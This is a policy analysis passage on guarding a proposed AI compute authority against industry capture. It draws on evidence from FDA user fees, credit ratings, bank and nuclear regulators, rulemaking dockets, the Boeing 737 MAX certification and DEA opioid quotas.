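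Both institutes hired some of their senior technical staff from among people who had worked for developers. These job histories don't show how anyone made decisions, and neither institute sets compute allowances. Christiano also spent several years at a nonprofit between working for a developer and joining his institute. Among the SEC's accountants, a gap of this kind was associated with less bias.

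After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may start a patent attorney on as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among examiners with a pay gap of that size. The gap in AI is much wider, and some experts have proposed paying an AI regulator's staff about $1 million a year. Higher pay would make outside jobs less attractive and might help staff stay long enough to lose old loyalties. Retention is already a problem in bank regulation, where Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later did. More educated staff left sooner.

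Developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose a researcher has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and she leaves for the authority after one. She owns $1 million of shares and forfeits $3 million. If the developer let her keep the unvested shares as a goodwill gesture, her wealth would depend on a company whose growth she was helping to limit. Vested shares may also be hard to sell. Alphabet's shares trade on a stock exchange, but employees of a private developer can usually sell only when the company allows it, so the developer would control when an official became free of the conflict. The authority could require recruits to give up unvested shares, compensate them with public money, and bar them from starting sensitive work until they had sold their vested shares.

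A two-year bar on working for any developer after leaving the authority would leave a researcher with badly dated skills, because frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, or about 25-fold over two years. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. This rapid growth also makes a long bar less necessary for protecting some secrets, since what an official knew about a rival's unreleased model may be worthless within a year. Knowledge of the authority's methods and friendships with its staff would last longer.

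As a compromise, the authority could bar departing staff from any work for a developer for six months to a year, on full pay, and then bar them from contacting the authority for a longer period. If ten people left each year, a full year's paid leave would cost $2 million a year at salaries of $200,000, or $10 million at salaries of $1 million. This would protect the authority's current information without making the job a career mistake, but it would do little to prevent favours given in the hope of a job after the bar ended.

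Staff who come from industry need different rules from those who leave for it. The authority could keep a former OpenAI employee away from OpenAI's evaluations for three to five years, in line with the SEC evidence, while letting her evaluate other developers' models. This works only if recruits come from several developers. If six of its ten evaluators had worked for the same one, only four could evaluate that developer's models. Recusal also doesn't work for the most important decision, setting a single growth rate for the whole industry, because that rate affects every former employer. For that decision, the authority would need enough people with no recent ties to any developer, including some it had trained itself, to review the work of colleagues with such ties.

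Whenever an evaluator left to join a developer, a compute authority could also have colleagues repeat the evaluator's tests of that developer's models from the previous year. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American credit rating agencies have had to disclose when an analyst joins a company that the analyst helped to rate, and to review the ratings involved. To repeat the tests, the authority would need to have kept the saved models, prompts and notes, and would need a legal right to keep using the models after the evaluator left.

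## Fee-funded regulators compared with others

Repeating tests, matching outside salaries and paying departing staff for a year would make a compute authority expensive to run. The source of that money could affect its decisions.

Regulators get their money in four main ways. A legislature can appropriate it from taxes. Firms can pay a fee with each application, or an annual levy. The law can also put the levy on another part of the supply chain, such as the companies that sell or rent out AI chips.

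| Source of money | Who can withhold it | Can payers leave? | Do lenient decisions raise revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature | No firm pays | Not directly, though politicians close to an industry may punish strictness |
| Fee for each application | Firms that choose not to apply | Yes, if another regulator can approve them | Yes, if easier approval attracts applications |
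| Annual levy | Firms that close, merge or move | Yes, if they can choose their regulator | Only if the levy grows with what the regulator permits |
| Levy on suppliers | The suppliers | Yes, by selling elsewhere | Yes, if it is a share of sales |

A legislature can also repeal any of these charges or let them expire. Revenue from a levy on chip sales would depend partly on the compute allowances the body sets, because developers with larger allowances would buy more chips.

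### Drug review and its deadlines

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for accepting target dates for its decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

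Fees now cover most of the cost of drug review at the FDA. The agency's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that they paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion spent that year, or 77 per cent. A company pays about $4.3 million when it submits a full application, whatever the agency later decides. It also pays about $400,000 a year for each of its products on the market.

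A formula in the law determines the total the agency aims to collect, so although each approved drug adds a product that owes the yearly fee, it mostly divides the same total among more products. The formula raises the total when submissions keep increasing, so the agency gains a little from attracting applications and hardly anything from approving them.

Companies have more influence when the fees come up for renewal. The FDA's power to collect them is renewed for five years at a time and next expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, points out that without renewal the agency would lose the money that funds much of its drug review. The agency negotiates the fees and the performance goals with industry, and Mondaq's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* explains that Congress regards the resulting bill as one it must pass.

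The latest agreement, for 2028 to 2032, took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Consumer groups met separately with the agency. Their sixth meeting, in April 2026, lasted two hours and was used to present an agreement that negotiators had already drafted, according to minutes published by FDA (2026).

One change in the PDUFA VIII talks shows the drug industry's bargaining power. The FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that held their first human trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for holding them in the United States. In the proposal described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the discount is half the application fee, which is about the same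 amount at current rates. This concession concerned where companies test drugs, so it is not evidence that the FDA would approve unsafe ones.

The better evidence on safety is about the deadlines. The agency promises to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law makes it keep that promise, but missing the dates could endanger its funding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that anyone can see a missed deadline and budget cuts can follow quickly, while the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

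*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, said the agency's own records also had errors, and published revised figures that still showed the link. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the revised data covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, which had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

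The 2012 study covered a longer period and used several measures of harm, including withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and drugs approved then had more problems on all these measures. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the rush cut short the last stage of review, when officials settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

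Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be riskier. Carpenter and his co-authors used statistical matching to compare similar drugs, but approval dates were not random, so this explanation remains possible. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

Even if the deadlines caused harm, the fees may not have. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded by taxes, or collect fees without deadlines. If developers paid a compute authority on the understanding that it would decide within 60 days, evaluators who had not finished testing would feel pressure to approve. A deadline would be less dangerous if missing it left last year's allowance in force and cost the authority no money.

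### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their history offers a more direct test of whether it matters who pays, because the customer changed while the product stayed the same. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974.

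Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain this, since it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

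The increase also occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. Issuers might have given S&P better information once they became its customers, which could have justified some higher ratings, but it is hard to see why that would have raised ratings only on those bonds. This is fairly strong evidence that who paid S&P affected its ratings, although it comes from one company's change of policy.

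Charging investors does not guarantee strict ratings either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they too benefit from a generous rating. A levy on chip makers or cloud companies would have the same weakness, because they also profit when the authority permits more compute.

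The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for their credit ratings. It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the mortgage markets of 2008 and 2009, better-rated securities defaulted less often. But a rating agency can rank every security correctly and still rate them all too highly. A compute authority could likewise identify the riskiest developer correctly and still give every developer too large an allowance.

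### Banks that could change regulator

American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and the choice determines who supervises them. Until 2011, mortgage lenders could also choose a thrift charter from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the OTS funded itself with fees it charged its lenders twice a year, based on each one's size, condition and complexity. If a lender changed charter, its fees went to another regulator instead.

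Washington Mutual paid the Office of Thrift Supervision more in fees than any other company, at least $30 million a year, which made up 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. According to Senate findings summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, examiners identified over 500 serious deficiencies at the company between 2004 and 2008, yet the office took no formal enforcement action. It also resisted attempts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the company's deposits, to regulate it more strictly. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008.

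The Senate investigators blamed the office's dependence on fees. That is plausible, but one failed bank cannot show how much the fees mattered. Washington Mutual also held about 20 per cent of the assets the office supervised, according to American Banker's *Wamu Vanishes, So May OTS and the Thrift Charter*. When the buyer, JPMorgan Chase, said it would not keep the thrift charter, observers immediately doubted that the office could survive. A tax-funded office would also have had reason to keep its largest bank, because a regulator with few firms to supervise is easy to abolish. Congress did abolish the office, and HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling OTS* notes that the law gave its work to the regulator of national banks.

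*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) offers better evidence on whether regulators apply the same rules differently. Under American law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, and both use the same five-point rating. A bank cannot choose which supervisor comes next, so lenient supervisors do not simply end up with the safer banks.

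Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then reversed some of the downgrades. The federal ratings seem to have been more accurate, because banks that federal supervisors had rated much more harshly than state supervisors had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating gap raised that likelihood by 40 per cent.

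Fees could partly explain the state regulators' leniency. State banking departments relied heavily on fees from the banks they chartered, whereas the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not charge these banks for examinations. But Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than anything else they examined, probably because officials did not want to restrict lending in a weak economy. States with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. They found no support for the revolving door as an explanation.

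A compute authority would face more competitive pressure if developers could choose their regulator. If regulators in several countries set their own allowances and relied on fees from the training runs they approved, a developer could threaten to train its next model elsewhere. A national authority with a legal monopoly would face no competition at home, but a developer might still move its data centres abroad.

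### Nuclear plants that cannot leave

Owners of commercial reactors in the United States cannot choose their regulator. They need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by law must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress sets the budget, and the commission then calculates the fees needed to raise that amount. Owners pay a yearly fee for each reactor, plus hourly charges when staff review or inspect their plant.

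The commission cannot enlarge its budget by prolonging inspections or making lenient decisions. It bills for inspectors' time whatever they find, but when it collects more in hourly charges, it needs less from the yearly fees. It also has much less reason than the OTS to fear losing a payer, because an owner can avoid the fees only by giving up its reactor licence.

Owners still want a smaller bill, and they can lobby the politicians who control it. A 2019 law limits the yearly fee for each reactor. In May 2025, an executive order required the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce that deadline by capping the hourly fees it could recover. If a difficult design took longer to review, staff might have to finish the work without further payment from the applicant. Compulsory fees prevent owners from switching regulators, but politicians can still attach conditions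 to them that favour speed.

### A charge on approved compute

The simplest fee for a compute authority would be a price for each unit of compute it approves. Suppose this brings in $100 million in the first year. If the authority permits growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude, approved compute rises by a factor of 1.58 and next year's revenue is $158 million. At 0.3 orders of magnitude, compute roughly doubles and revenue is about $200 million, or about 26 per cent more than at the lower rate.

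The extra $41 million would pay for 41 evaluators paid $1 million each. This could matter even if nobody at the authority were corrupt, because a director who wanted a better laboratory could sincerely believe that the authority would supervise faster growth more competently with more money.

The gap also widens each year. After five years, the charge would raise $1 billion a year at 0.2 OOM and $3.2 billion at 0.3 OOM. A legislature would surely reduce the price per unit long before then, but if it did so only every few years, the authority would still gain from generous decisions in between.

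A fixed levy removes the link between the authority's revenue and the allowance it sets. The law could set a total of, say, $150 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and divide it among frontier developers. The authority would receive the same amount whether it chose 0.2 or 0.3 OOM. The law could still make developers with more compute pay a larger share, since that would change only how the total is divided.

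The FDA's workload adjustment is reasonable because each application takes staff time. A compute authority could similarly receive more funding when it had more models to test. If the adjustment depended on FLOP instead, the authority would again be rewarded for permitting growth.

Even with a fixed levy, a handful of companies would provide all the money. With five equal payers, each would contribute $30 million, or 20 per cent of the authority's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever paid the OTS. If one stopped training frontier models or refused to pay while fighting the levy in court, the authority would have to raise the others' bills to $37.5 million each or lose a fifth of its budget.

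A reserve would help a compute authority cope with the loss of a payer. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA had enough unspent drug fees to run the programme for about 11.5 weeks, or 22 per cent of a year. A reserve of that size would let the authority replace one lost payer's money for about a year. The government could go further by collecting the levy itself and paying the authority its full budget whether or not developers had paid, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. A developer that withheld its share would then be in dispute with the treasury, and the authority's evaluators would still be paid.

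The levy should also have no expiry date. If it lapsed every five years, developers could negotiate over deadlines and testing methods each time, as drug companies do. They would probably question the spending too. *PDUFA VIII*, from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that drug companies questioned spending in the latest talks.

### What fees can protect

Lack of money can bias a regulator too, as the results for American states suggest. An authority without enough evaluators would have to accept more of what developers told it. Taxpayers might object to salaries of $1 million, but such salaries are easier to justify if developers pay for them. The FDA's fee formula already includes $4 million a year for hiring and keeping scientific and technical staff.

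Charging more than one kind of fee can keep a regulator's income steady. In 2024 the FDA collected 25 per cent less from application fees than it expected, partly because many applicants were exempt. But yearly product fees, which brought in much more money, were 6 per cent higher than expected, so total revenue was only 0.1 per cent below target.

Fees can also discourage a legislature from cutting a regulator's other funding. The FDA may spend its drug fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review, based on what it spent in 1997 and adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. Congress therefore cannot replace all the tax money with fees, and the industry would oppose a cut below the minimum because the agency would lose its fees as well. But a Congress that wanted to stop drug review could use the same rule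 to do it.

Fees do not protect a regulator from its own government, as the FDA's staff cuts in 2025 showed. According to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 posts at the agency, nearly 20 per cent of its workforce, although fees paid for most of drug review. The effect on drug review is less clear. The agency's count of full-time posts there rose from 5,001 to 5,153 that year, but the count includes people on paid leave, some of whom may have been leaving.

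The agency spent about 8 per cent less than its revenue target, and its reserve of unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million. Its main drug centre created four extra reviewer posts to handle a growing workload but had filled only one by the end of the year. In such circumstances, a compute authority would benefit from a levy only if it had legal power to hire staff and set their pay without the government's approval.

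## Rulemaking records: who comments, who meets officials, and what a public docket changes

A compute authority with a secure budget and able staff would still hear mostly from developers. A public docket is a published file of the evidence, comments and contacts behind a decision. It would let other people see what developers had said and respond to it. American agencies have kept dockets for decades, and researchers have used them to count who takes part and to compare what people asked for with what the agencies did.

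### How a docket works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency generally makes a binding rule in four steps.

1. It publishes a proposed rule and invites comments.
2. Anyone may comment in writing, and most agencies post the comments on a public website.
3. The agency must consider the comments. It then publishes a final rule and explains how it responded to the significant ones.
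4. People whom the rule affects can challenge it in court, where judges review it against the docket.

The third step matters because an agency that ignored a detailed, well-supported objection could lose in court, so such objections often lead to changes. But a court may require a second round of comments if the final rule departs too far from the proposal. Deleting a requirement rarely creates that risk, while adding one may. If a compute authority proposed growth of 0.2 OOM a year on three conditions, it could more safely drop one of them after hearing comments than add a fourth. It could reduce this bias toward looser rules by including stricter options in the proposal.

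### What comments change

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty examined lobbying registrations and found that business groups also dominate the lobbying of agencies, at least as much as they dominate the lobbying of legislatures.

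Political attention may limit such influence. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, looked at 40 rules and found that attention from Congress, but not from the president, constrained interest groups. A yearly hearing on the compute allowance might therefore help, unless developers had already won over the legislators.

More recent work suggests that agencies often cite comments without acting on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. A researcher who counted how often a compute authority cited each developer would therefore overestimate the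 developers' influence.

### Contacts before the proposal

Most of this research covers the period after an agency publishes its proposal. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, also studied the period before it, for 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules limiting toxic air pollution from different industries. The EPA had no legal duty to log contacts before a proposal, but it had logged many, and law students sorted them by date, type and sender.

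| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

EPA and industry also exchanged 86 written messages per rule about the agency's formal requests for information. Industry's share of the comments was well above the 57 per cent in Yackee and Yackee's sample, which covered four agencies.

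Some of this imbalance was unavoidable, because the law required EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants achieved, and the plants' owners had the figures. The contacts also don't prove influence, since nobody can know what EPA would have proposed without them. But companies thought the early stage mattered. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". An AI developer could likewise draft a method for counting efficiency gains and give it to the body that sets compute allowances before its staff really start work on one.

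EPA made changes in response to 13 of the 22 significant issues that commenters raised about a typical rule, and 83 per cent of the significant changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected over half of the requests to strengthen a rule, but only about a third of the requests to weaken one. This evidence is weaker than the contact counts because the students' classifications of some changes were unreliable, the researchers could not separate major changes from minor ones, and they assumed that industry had asked for whatever weakened a rule. EPA may also have proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected to relax them later.

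About 70 per cent of the rules changed again after they were final. Those rules averaged five revisions each, and most of the revisions were made without public comment. A compute authority that granted waivers during the year would need to put the waivers in the docket too.

Public interest groups had mainly fought over timing. Courts ordered EPA to issue 66 of the 90 rules after lawsuits over missed deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of those suits. They suspect the rush made EPA depend even more on industry for facts. They chose EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts and cosy relationships, so they attribute the imbalance more to the procedure than to weak officials.

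### Too much information

A regulator can also have more information than it can use. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes how this can give an industry control over a decision. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but sets almost no limit on how much anyone may send. Well-funded participants send letters, memoranda, comments, petitions and appeals, and officials spend their time answering them instead of forming their own view. Groups with less money cannot afford to keep reading, so they drop out, and nobody is left to point out which material is irrelevant.

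Wagner calls this information capture and argues that it can happen to officials determined to resist industry, and even when no company intends it. It would therefore often fail Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires proof that the industry acted knowingly.

Suppose five developers each sent a compute authority 2,000 pages of technical evidence. If each page took an hour to check on average, checking all of them would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five people could work in a year. To finish in two months, the authority would need over 30 people working on it full time. AI systems could do much of the reading, but developers could also use them to write more. The authority would also probably be relying on a system made by one of those developers.

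Wagner proposes requiring participants to filter the information they submit. A compute authority could set a page limit, require data in a standard format, and ask each developer to list the figures that, if wrong, would change the allowance.

### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

The best evidence on AI comes from Tran and colleagues, who examined 40 federal dockets from 10 agencies. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing very short ones and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In tests, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations that people had marked by hand. They compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

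Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

Many commenters cited their own work, and businesses did not stand out here either. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. This comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers present it as a lead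 for further study.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone show little sign of information capture. That seems right, but counting citations misses some of the most important evidence. A developer that described its own unpublished test results without citing anything would appear to have supplied no evidence, although a compute authority might need those results more than any published paper. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the citations affected what officials did. And if companies mostly make their case in meetings, as they did with EPA, they have less need to cite sources in their comments.

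### A docket for compute allowances

A docket would help most with claims that outsiders can check themselves. Academics could use models with public weights to check the authority's estimate of efficiency gains, and a rival could point out that a training method a developer described as new was already in wide use. If the authority had published its estimate first, everyone could also see how much the estimate changed after the authority heard from developers. Outsiders could do much less to check claims about a model that only its developer had tested.

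The authority could not simply publish those tests. Detailed results might reveal a training method that a developer had spent heavily to find, or show attackers which safeguards fail and how.

Consultation also takes time, and the figures go out of date while it runs. Suppose the authority collected last year's figures in January, published a proposal at the end of March, took comments for 60 days and spent three months answering them. It would decide at the end of August, and the allowance would take effect the next January, when the figures were a year old. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen tenfold by then. The authority could save time by consulting at length on its method every three years and taking only brief comments on each year's new figures. Developers would then lobby harder over the method, since it would last longer.

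Lawsuits could cause further delay. If a challenge suspended the limit altogether, a developer would gain by suing even if it expected to lose. It would gain much less if last year's allowance stayed in force until the court ruled.

### A framework without a public record

The United States already has a process, barely visible to outsiders, for reviewing frontier models. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

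The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the US government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the government had disclosed neither the participating companies nor the legal basis. The government released 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had since declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it made in September.

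Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, on grounds that included national security and confidential commercial information. Most were messages telling AI companies which customers could use a model before its release, which may well be sensitive information. The government also withheld the seven-page framework itself and the record that it said covered the legal authority. Without the records, outsiders cannot tell whether companies shaped the terms, though the withholding is not itself evidence of capture.

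Information requests would be a poor substitute for a docket even under a more willing government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the request backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. That is almost half of a yearly allowance cycle.

### Partial answers

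Logs of meetings with officials would cover a stage of rulemaking that formal comments miss. Researchers have used such records to study lobbying at OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, summarises their results in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. More lobbying was associated with larger changes to rules, though this does not prove that the lobbying caused the changes. The process also tended to favour business, even though the meetings were recorded.

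A compute authority should start its log when staff begin work on the next allowance, and include calls, messages and any draft text that a developer supplies. Its evaluators might talk to developers every day, so the log would have to separate routine technical questions from arguments about the allowance, or it would be too long to use.

The authority could publish a summary of secret results and put the details in a sealed annex. With only five developers, even a summary can reveal a lot. If it reported an average efficiency gain of 4 times, a developer whose own gain was 2 times could work out that its rivals averaged 4.5 times. Publishing a range would reveal less. The authority could also list every sealed document with the reason for sealing it, as the White House did in its letter, and open the annex after two years, when most of the technical secrets would be out of date. The authority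 should decide what to seal, because a developer would have reason to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

Outside reviewers with security clearance could read the annex and publish a signed statement on whether it supports the decision. The authority might favour agreeable reviewers if it chose them itself, so drawing them at random from an approved pool would be safer, as it was for Gujarat's auditors.

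Reviewers would check the evidence the authority had gathered, but somebody also needs to ask for evidence it lacked. Wagner suggests appointing advocates for groups that would otherwise be unrepresented. Six advocates at $1 million each would cost 4 per cent of a $150 million budget. They would need access to the sealed annex and the right to request tests and to sue. Their brief would be hard to write, since the public includes people who fear faster AI and people who hope to benefit from it. Telling them to challenge the weakest evidence behind each proposed allowance might work better than giving them a growth rate to defend.

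Wagner also proposes that courts defer more to an agency when its decision has drawn vigorous and balanced participation. Under that rule, a compute authority would have its own reason to want a capable advocate, because a vigorously contested allowance would be easier to defend if a developer sued.

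## Official inquiries into regulators that relied on industry: aircraft, opioid quotas and resident bank examiners

Dockets and contact logs record what companies told officials, but they seldom show what officials did with the information. Official inquiries can go further, because investigators can demand internal documents and question staff. But governments usually order inquiries after a disaster or a scandal, so they show how reliance on industry goes wrong but not how often it does. Few people ask for an inquiry into a safe period. For example, no passenger died in an accident on a large American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, although the American aviation regulator had delegated work to manufacturers for decades.

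### Company employees who certified an aircraft

Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets large manufacturers set up units of their own employees to do much of the work. Members of these units review safety analyses, observe tests and approve design changes on the FAA's behalf, but the company pays and manages them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

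In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amended version of the existing 737. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare conditions at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor had activated MCAS.

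The FAA then asked an international panel of regulators, with members from NASA and the FAA itself, to review the certification. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plan for certifying it (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that too few FAA specialists had worked on the new design and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who approved design changes for the FAA. The panel also found that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately about the software (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019).

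The FAA had too few people to notice a problem, and Boeing had not told them enough to know where to look. More engineers would have helped only if they had learned that the software had changed. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the low-speed change to the software. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The admission partly meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry acted knowingly, but it concerns one decision, and capture means a repeated pattern.

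Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the committee's 18-month investigation. The committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In one such dispute, over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, the FAA had the expertise it needed, but its managers decided against using it.

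Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, who may contact the agency directly.
- Supervisors at the company who interfere with a member's work for the FAA face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about software that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.
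- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- FAA engineers and inspectors can report concerns about certification confidentially.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members of its unit, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and about whom to lay off first. The law seems to have improved the arrangement, though Boeing still employs the people doing the checking.

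Like the FAA, a compute authority might want to delegate testing to the companies it regulates, because their staff know the products best. It would also have to watch for late changes like the one to MCAS, since a developer could submit a model for assessment and then improve it considerably with further training. The authority would need a rule that any such change reopens the assessment.

### A yearly allowance for opioids

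The closest existing parallel to a compute allowance is the quota that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets for opioid painkillers. Each year, the DEA decides how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. It is supposed to allow enough for medicine, research, exports and reserve stocks, and no more. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes the process:

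1. Manufacturers apply for the amounts they want for the next year.
2. The DEA proposes a national total for each drug and invites public comments.
3. It sets the total and divides it. Companies that make the raw drug receive shares of the total, and companies that turn it into pills receive separate limits on how much they may buy.
4. Companies can apply for more at any time, and the DEA generally revises the total midway through the year.

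The DEA considers manufacturers' past production and expected needs, but it also has independent data. It buys prescription figures from a data company, tracks shipments through its own system and receives a forecast of medical need from the FDA.

The quota for oxycodone, the drug in the painkiller OxyContin, rose from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). It grew by a factor of about 4.5 in eleven years, or 0.06 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. At 0.2 OOM a year, compute would grow by the same factor in a little over three years.

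The inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond to rising opioid abuse. The DEA cut the oxycodone quota slightly from 2014 to 2016 and made its first large cut in 2017, from 139,150 to 101,500 kilograms. It could have acted sooner, because its rules already let it consider "any relevant factor" in setting quotas, which would have included diversion, the movement of legally made drugs to illegal users. It had also been stricter in 2002, when it demanded more evidence from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and set the company's quota below its request.

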